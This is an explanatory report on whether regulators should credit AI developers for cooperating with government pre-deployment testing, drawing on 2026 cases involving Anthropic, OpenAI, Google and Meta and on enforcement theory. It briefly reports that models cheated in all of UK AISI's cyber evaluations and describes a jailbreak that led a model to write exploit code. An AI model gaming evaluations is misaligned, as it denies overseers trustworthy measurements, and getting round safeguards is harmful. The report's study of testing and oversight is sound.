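# Should cooperation with government AI safety testing affect how regulators treat a developer, and how can that cooperation be verified?

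## Government testing of AI models before release, and the question of credit

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer, the company that built it, releases it. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public office to do this in 2023. These offices are government evaluators, which test models but cannot fine or license developers. Regulators are public authorities that can inspect, fine, restrict or approve a developer or its models. The largest American developers now give government evaluators early access by agreement, which raises the question of whether regulators should treat a developer that has opened its models to testing for years more gently than one that has refused. Whatever the answer, someone has to establish what the developer actually did.

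### What a government evaluator does

Testing starts with access. The developer lets evaluators use a model that the public has not seen, sometimes an unfinished version. A finished product normally comes with safeguards, meaning measures that stop the model from giving harmful help, such as training that leads it to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block what slips past the training. Evaluators who saw only the finished product would learn how well those measures hold up, and much less about what the model could do for someone who got around them. So developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 announcement. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the measurement agency that houses the American evaluator.)

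Evaluators then look for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British evaluator, lists four areas of work: the help a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation, the strength of the safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators. The American evaluator has a narrower remit. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

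To measure a model's cyber capabilities, the British evaluator, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the model into a simulated computer network and records how far it gets through a long chain of attack steps. The institute reported that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from end to end. Its staff also attack models' safeguards, looking for inputs that get past them.

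Scores of this kind depend on the test conditions. UK AISI found that its measurements of an AI agent's capability changed when it raised the cap on the agent's computing power, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A thorough result requires time, computing power and a version of the model that does not refuse the test tasks. The developer controls much of this, so it can cooperate to different degrees. For example, one developer might hand over a model a month before release with the safeguards off and fix the faults that evaluators find, while another might provide the finished product a few days before release and change nothing. Both could truthfully announce that a government had tested their model. A developer's cooperation record documents what it gave evaluators, when it did so, and what it did with the findings.

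Evaluators report to both the developer and the government. The developer can use the feedback to improve its product, and NIST describes such improvements as voluntary. Specialists from several American agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the evaluator convenes on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The public learns much less. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the British institute would at first publish selected results but keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The developer decides whether to release the model, whatever the evaluators find.

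### From two institutes to five American developers

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first global summit on AI safety. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden issued the same year. Both relied on developers' voluntary cooperation from the start. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, traces American testing to 2023, when the Biden White House got leading developers to promise to test their systems before release.

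On August 29, 2024, the American institute signed formal memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Within four months, the two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

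Both offices changed their names in 2025. The British one, AISI, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on February 14. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department described that change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Luke James judged in a May 2026 article for Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, that CAISI's core function had stayed largely the same.

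On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, so all five major American developers were now taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. Also on May 5, Microsoft began a collaboration with UK AISI. Google DeepMind had expanded its own collaboration with UK AISI in December 2025.

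At the end of September, President Trump instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the American evaluator, CAISI, had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office is small for its task, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ran as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and a White House office had recently asked its officials to report to it informally, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reported.

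### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework

The agreements with CAISI are one American channel for testing. President Trump ordered another on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns the cyber defence of government systems, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a scheme with other agencies.

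The scheme begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and several other officials. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The definition does not consider biological and chemical risks, which CAISSI also tests for.

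A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations that receive a model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the developer and the government choose the partners together. The public may get the model later than the partners. Anthropic had done something similar on its own initiative in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release.

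Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. This clause restricts only what agencies may read into that section, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing and leaves Congress free to legislate. The order also creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that cooperated fully could not sue on the basis of the order if officials later treated it no better than one that did not cooperate.

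Officials finished the framework by the deadline of August 1, 2026, according to a White House official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, who did not describe its contents. The order had called for officials to design the framework with AI developers. Yet on August 4, the day the White House was due to brief the industry, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* noted in October that CAISI has a part in the framework, but nobody has said publicly how its work and the NSA's fit together.

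The administration has not published the framework's text. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from September. Outsiders learn about participation mostly from the participants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

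### How a record could change a developer's treatment

Formally, evaluators and regulators are quite separate. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. CAISI's published tasks range from guidelines and voluntary agreements to opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and include no power to punish or approve anyone.

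Information from testing can still reach regulators. The British paper provides for the institute to share findings with them where appropriate. Under the US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, regulators are to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, Tom's Hardware reported. A regulator might therefore learn both what evaluators found and how the developer behaved during testing. Neither document specifies how the regulator should use information about the developer's behaviour.

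A developer receives cooperation credit if a regulator treats it more favourably because of its cooperation record. This credit could take at least six forms.

- The regulator could inspect the developer less often. A small agency has to choose where to send its staff, and a good record is one possible basis for the choice.
- Fines could be smaller. Two developers break the same rule; the one that gave evaluators full access and acted on their warnings pays less.
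- The regulator could presume compliance, which means treating the developer as having met a legal duty until evidence shows otherwise. The work of proving a breach then falls on the regulator.
- Approval could come faster, in any system where a developer needs permission before release. Executive Order 14409 authorises no such system.
- Government contracts could go more readily to developers that take part in testing. The agency that awards them may have no regulatory role at all, but for a developer with large public customers the loss of a contract can hurt more than a fine.
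- Liability could shrink. Lawmakers could write a safe harbour, a rule that shields a developer from lawsuits or penalties if it meets stated conditions, and make participation in testing one of the conditions.

Mistakes do more harm with some of these forms of credit than with others. An inspector who trusted the wrong developer can return the following month. A safe harbour that turns out to cover a reckless developer may leave injured people without compensation, and lawmakers cannot easily undo that protection after the harm has occurred.

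All six can also be reversed, so that regulators treat a developer more harshly if it refuses access or conceals something. Rewards and penalties are hard to separate here, because rewarding a developer that takes part puts competitors that stay out at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues already see this in the American framework. They write that the order contains no penalty for non-participation, but that developers that decline may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and being selected as trusted partners. If they are right, the United States already has a form of credit, but no published rule for earning it.

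Cooperation with one part of a government also does not guarantee goodwill from another. In March 2026, while Anthropic was still working with CAISI, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models were suspended the same year.

### Whether the record should count, and who can check it

Whether regulators should give credit for cooperation depends partly on whether developers that open their models to evaluators also tend to behave more safely when no evaluator is present. If they do, a record of cooperation is a useful guide to risk. The answer also depends on how developers would respond to credit, which might draw more of them into testing or teach them to make a show of cooperating.

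Even if everyone agreed that a good record of cooperation deserved credit, regulators would find that record hard to verify. They would need to know which version of a model the developer handed over, how long evaluators had it, and whether the faults they found remained at release. Under the American framework, an outside authority, such as a state regulator, cannot read the terms of participation and may not know who took part. It would have to rely on the developer's account or on whatever the evaluators are free to disclose.

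Views on whether cooperation should earn credit fall into roughly three groups. Supporters of credit want regulators to go easier on developers with a good, documented record of cooperation, arguing that companies will share more if they benefit from it. Supporters of compulsory testing would require it of every developer of the most capable models and give no credit for meeting that requirement. Supporters of separation would keep testing voluntary and its results out of enforcement, because a developer that expects its disclosures to reach a regulator has a reason to disclose less.

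## How cooperating developers were treated in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had agreed in 2024 to give it early access. Meta, the only large American developer without a testing agreement, released new models that summer and autumn, and no restriction on them is known. No American agency had published a rule on how cooperation should affect a developer's treatment, so the best evidence of whether it did is the reasons officials gave at the time.

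### Anthropic: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

By then Anthropic had worked with American agencies on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had also spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable, or attacking its safeguards to find weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once.

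Unnamed people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release. The report, which ran in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, does not identify the agencies. Since CAISI cannot formally approve releases, the approval may have meant that evaluators raised no objection.

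The same department suspended the model on Friday, June 12. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and a US official later confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

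The stated reason for the directive was national security. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, took the findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the directive.

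Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, had less at stake and made a similar point. She told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect comparable abilities in OpenAI's and Google's models. The freeze did not cover OpenAI's models.

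This difference in treatment led to suspicion about the government's motive, because Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon over being designated a supply chain risk. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reasoned that if the directive was genuine policy and not retribution for that dispute, other developers would face the same restrictions. The administration denied any connection, and a US official said that a patch for the jailbreak could end the standoff. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, connected the two in a post, writing that events kept proving him right to have thrown the company out of his department. Hegseth's department did not issue the directive, though, so his post is better evidence of his own view of Anthropic than of the Commerce Department's reasons.

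Officials did not publicly cite Anthropic's cooperation record for or against the company when they imposed the controls. The record did not earn the company a warning, time to fix the fault or a written explanation.

### The terms on which Commerce lifted the controls

Over the following weekend Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington. In about two weeks it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to government-approved American organisations, as Associated Press' *Trump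 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported.

CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own evaluators thought highly of the safeguards in place when it suspended the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter to the company. The New York Times saw it, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald, and so did Reuters, whose account appears in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. According to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to:

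- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic could therefore keep every commitment and still lose access to its market because of something a rival, a foreign government or another researcher did. Neither news report mentions a deadline or a test for deciding whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

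Even so, Lutnick's letter contains the clearest case in 2026 of a developer getting credit for cooperation. He justified lifting the controls by saying that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government". Those steps were taken after the suspension to repair a specific fault, and he did not cite the two years of testing before it. He also wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests a licensing system, although the executive order of June 2 expressly stated that it did not create one.

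Anthropic's own list of promises, published on June 30, went further than the three undertakings. The company offered designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the evaluators. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to show it threat reports before publishing them. It also promised to set aside staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, but Anthropic made the promises after 18 days of export controls on its best products, which a regulator should consider before counting them as voluntary cooperation.

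In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the directive met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

### OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also had a record of cooperation when the administration asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported on June 5 that the company would comply with the voluntary order. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the Anthropic suspension, and the White House had been able to preview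 what the model could do.

The administration nevertheless asked OpenAI in late June to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of adequate safeguards. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, wanted to know that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, perhaps because one part of his department had reportedly cleared Fable before another suspended it.

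Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Altman telling his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would mean officials could veto a customer. OpenAI's public announcement on June 26, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, in which case officials might only have received a list.

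In the same announcement OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It said it was complying because it saw this as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. By OpenAI's own assessment, the government had stepped in before the model had reached "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which the company's internal safety rules call for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own.

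CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI met with officials, and on July 7 the administration gave permission for a wide launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview began. Axios described the government and the companies as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". After the process ended, Altman called it "very productive" and said it was a first attempt that both sides could improve on, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

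OpenAI's cooperation did not spare it from restriction, which officials justified by the model's capability, though it may have made the restriction milder. Anthropic received a binding order three days after launch and had to withdraw a product from customers, while OpenAI received a request before launch and lost about two weeks. But officials already knew what GPT-5.6 could do, at least partly because OpenAI had shown them. A developer that did not share its plans would have given them less reason to intervene before launch, and other companies will have noticed that.

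It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. The administration described its scheme as voluntary, and President Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to compel disclosures from AI companies. Axios still reported that the industry was under significant pressure to collaborate. OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were under export controls, which must have made refusing look risky.

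OpenAI's next major model, Astra, had an easier release. In early August the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the model then went through the voluntary review. OpenAI released it broadly as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

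Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The overview describes no government limit on customers. So a model more dangerous than GPT-5.6 on OpenAI's own scale reached the public without the staged release that officials had asked for in June. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials were rewarding OpenAI for its early warning, were satisfied by the stronger safeguards, or had a working procedure by September that they lacked in June.

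Google also said, on July 21, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini reports no limit on that launch.

### Meta: no agreement and no known consequence

Meta was not part of the agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026, and it had none from earlier years. By June the administration was pressing it to submit its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, cited the New York Times in calling Meta the last holdout among major American developers. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon" (Quartz, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements. At the start of July the Times still described Meta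 as the only major US developer without an agreement.

That position does not seem to have changed. Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced an agreement by early December. Meta did take part in the discussions, and Forlini lists it among the companies at the August 4 White House meeting on the draft framework. Meta may also have gone through an undisclosed review.

Meanwhile, Meta kept releasing models. It launched Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9 (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026), the day GPT-5.6 finally became public. Muse Wonder followed in October with Meta's own risk assessment. Meta could not rule out that the model would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but it rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower (Help Net Security, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards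 for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026). Neither report describes a government test or a limit on release.

The pressure in June is thus the only known consequence of Meta's position. Officials' stated reasons for restricting other developers suggest that Meta may have escaped restriction because its models worried them less, rather than because it stayed out of testing. They intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI over Mythos-class cyber capability, and nobody in government has publicly placed a Meta model in that class. The June order covers only cyber capability, so even a high chemical or biological risk would not make Muse Wonder a covered frontier model. But officials may also have left Meta unrestricted because they had not examined its models.

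### The dispute over access for UK AISI

A developer can also face two governments that want different things. On September 24 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official reason, which was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior administration official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

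If it was a standing policy, it had not stopped British testers from attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch, though American testers may have gone first then too. No one had published such a policy, so a developer could have learned of it only from officials.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the US government to widen access. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

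The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, so that developers could again give British testers early access without offending Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated the report but included no immediate response from the administration or the two companies. The public record gives no reason for the change.

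For at least two and a half weeks, Anthropic could not satisfy both the British and American governments. Giving Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI would have honoured a voluntary arrangement with the British but gone against the White House. Anthropic held the model back, and a British regulator who gave credit for complete access would mark it down for that, even though it seems to have been following its own government's wishes. The June directive had created a sharper conflict. It barred all foreign nationals from the two models, which by its terms included British government evaluators, and Anthropic would have breached export controls by letting them continue.

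### What so few cases can support

Anthropic, an American developer, was suddenly restricted despite its long testing record, so such a record does not guarantee protection. Meta went without a testing agreement for months and still released new models. Neither case shows how often such things would happen or whether cooperation affected the outcome.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is badly confounded. Both companies cooperated, and both had models that worried officials for similar reasons. But Anthropic also had a public quarrel with the Pentagon, a reported jailbreak from a well-connected investor and a model already on the market. Any of these could explain why officials treated it more harshly. It is also impossible to know how Anthropic would have fared without its record of cooperation. A company whose engineers did not already know their counterparts at CAISI might have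 waited much longer than 18 days.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources, and the government has kept its standards secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, relays critics' warning that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The events of 2026 cannot confirm or rule that out. It would be more informative if a developer without a testing agreement released a model with Mythos-class cyber capability. If officials restricted that developer faster or for longer than they restricted OpenAI, that would be some evidence that cooperation had been earning developers better treatment.

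The table sets out each developer's cooperation and treatment, with any criterion that the government had made public.

| Developer and model | Cooperation given | Treatment by the US government | Published criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Nearly two years of pre-deployment testing; US and British red-teaming before launch | Binding suspension three days after release; controls lifted after 18 days in return for undertakings | None for the suspension; undertakings known from press reports of Lutnick's letter |
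| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (June and July) | Early preview of plans and capabilities; further CAISI testing | Request for a limited release; wide launch 13 days later | None |
| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | Access before release | No reported limit | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Early notice of a slowdown; review under the voluntary framework | Broad release with no reported limit on customers | None; framework unpublished |
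| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September) | Apparent compliance with the request to withhold the model from UK AISI | No reported reward; request reportedly reversed by October 11 | None; an unnamed official described a policy of US review first |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Wonder (July and October) | No known testing agreement; attendance at the August framework meeting | Pressure to sign in June; no reported restriction | None |

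## The case for rewarding cooperation

In 2026, American developers could not look up what credit they would get for cooperating with testing. Supporters of such credit consider this a practical mistake, because a developer that gains nothing from testing can withdraw. Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, argues for compulsory vetting partly because developers can "walk away at any time". Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president could require them to take part. They reviewed the statutes he might use, including the Defense Production Act, and found no clear power to compel a developer to hand over a model.

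Cooperating with testing takes up a developer's engineering time and may delay a release. In a briefing on the June 2026 executive order, the law firm Ropes & Gray also pointed to the risk of exposing intellectual property while the government holds an unreleased model. It added that courts might later demand data on software flaws that a company had shared through the order's planned clearinghouse. Early access can also give officials grounds to ask for a limited launch, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-5.6. The developer bears these burdens, while much of the benefit of finding a fault early goes to the public. If regulators treat developers the same whether or not they cooperate, a developer can avoid these burdens by refusing, and others have a reason to do the same.

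Developers have nonetheless cooperated without any promised reward. Ball and Frazier suggest that they want to avoid the headlines that would follow if an untested model led to a wave of cyberattacks, and that a working voluntary scheme may keep a compulsory one away. These are good reasons to take part, but weaker reasons to hand over a version without safeguards a month before release, since outsiders rarely learn which version evaluators received. Credit would matter most for this part of cooperation, which is burdensome and does little for a developer's public reputation.

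### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

The theory behind this position comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which tried to settle a dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and people who trusted persuasion. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including pharmaceuticals, coal mining and nursing homes. He found that the same manager could put profit first on one occasion and patients or the law first on another. When profit came first, managers exploited a regulator who relied on persuasion alone. But a regulator who punished first insulted managers who had meant to comply, spent too much time in court and encouraged companies to look for loopholes.

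Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that John Scholz had already applied to regulation. Scholz treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each can gain by cheating a trusting partner. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates at first, punishes the firm if it cheats, and cooperates again once it reforms. This gives a firm that cares only about money a reason to cooperate, and it spares a firm that meant to behave well the insult of early punishment.

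Rewarding cooperation requires more than one kind of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the options in an enforcement pyramid. In their example, most cases end at the base, with persuasion. If a firm does not respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown, and finally permanent loss of its licence. The regulator moves back down as the firm improves. An agency that can only revoke licences is in a weak position, because firms know it will rarely dare to do so.

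By this standard, the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 was only partly responsive. The department eased its measures once the company had dealt with the fault, but it had skipped the milder steps that should have come first. If the department had published an enforcement pyramid, Anthropic's two years of cooperation could have earned it a definite benefit, such as the right to a warning first.

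Tit-for-tat depends on repeated dealings, since a firm that will never meet the regulator again can cheat and leave. The theory fits AI developers well in this respect, because a handful of them regularly bring new models to the same officials. The size of the possible harm is a bigger problem, because a tit-for-tat regulator punishes cheating only after it happens. If a nursing home ties its residents to their chairs, inspectors can stop it on the next visit, but if a model helps someone shut down a power grid, even one violation may do too much harm. Responsive regulation is therefore a better argument for gentler enforcement against cooperative developers than for testing their models less.

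Some evidence suggests that harsh enforcement can backfire. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental regulation, cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance. It also cites research in which monetary incentives, especially small ones, crowded out people's own wish to obey the law. Credit for cooperation might have the same effect if a token discount led a developer's managers to see testing as a poor bargain instead of a duty.

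### How large the reward should be

Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much a violator should save by reporting itself in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their basic model, a firm can gain by breaking a rule, and the authority inspects firms at random and fines the violators it finds. If the chance of inspection is *p* and the fine is *s*, a violator expects to lose *p* × *s*. A firm that cares only about average gains and losses will break the rule if it would gain more than that.

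Suppose a firm that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $50 million, so its expected penalty is $10 million. The regulator then offers a guaranteed penalty of just under $10 million to any firm that reports its own violation. Violators will report, because doing so slightly lowers their expected penalty. But the offer hardly changes which firms break the rule, since breaking it is still worthwhile only for those that stand to gain more than about $10 million.

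Self-reporting lets the authority get the same behaviour from firms with fewer inspections. If 30 out of 100 firms break the rule, nobody reports, and the authority inspects a fifth of all firms, it inspects 20 and catches about six violators. If all 30 violators report themselves, it inspects a fifth of the other 70, or 14 firms. Reporting may also limit the damage, as when early notice of a toxic spill allows a quicker clean-up.

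If the reporting penalty were $15 million, violators would stay silent and risk being caught. If it were $2 million, they would all report, but the firm with $8 million to gain would now break the rule, pay the penalty and keep $6 million. The right discount is *s* × (1 − *p*), which in this example is $40 million, or 80% of the fine. The discount should shrink as detection becomes more likely. At an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $40 million and the discount should be only $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real authorities often offer too small a discount and so receive fewer reports than they could.

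A developer that hands over a model for testing has usually broken no rule, so there is no fine to reduce, and it may not know what the evaluators will find. But it still has to weigh the delay and possible restrictions that come with disclosure against the risk that officials will learn of the danger anyway and react more harshly. A developer that compared how OpenAI and Meta fared in the summer of 2026 could conclude, rightly or wrongly, that silence was the better choice. Credit for cooperation would have to be large enough to change that conclusion.

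Giving credit for cooperation can also weaken deterrence. Suppose, in the same example, that a regulator promises developers that cooperate in testing 30% off any later fine, whatever the violation. The $50 million fine falls to $35 million and the expected penalty from $10 million to $7 million, so these developers have less reason to obey any other rule. Testing could offset this by exposing more violations. If cooperation raises the chance of detection from 20% to 30%, the expected penalty becomes $10.5 million, slightly more than before. A general discount therefore preserves deterrence only if cooperation helps the regulator detect more violations. It would not help if evaluators kept their findings from regulators, as supporters of separation want.

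### Sorting developers by their record

Regulators can also give credit in the form of lighter inspection. The economist Winston Harrington built an influential model of this in 1988 to explain a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, describes how firms complied a significant part of the time even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

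In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the first group and fines violators there little or nothing, while it inspects the second group often and imposes larger fines. If inspectors catch a firm in the first group violating the rules, it moves to the second and can return only after they find it complying. The threat of staying in the second group adds to the fine's deterrent effect.

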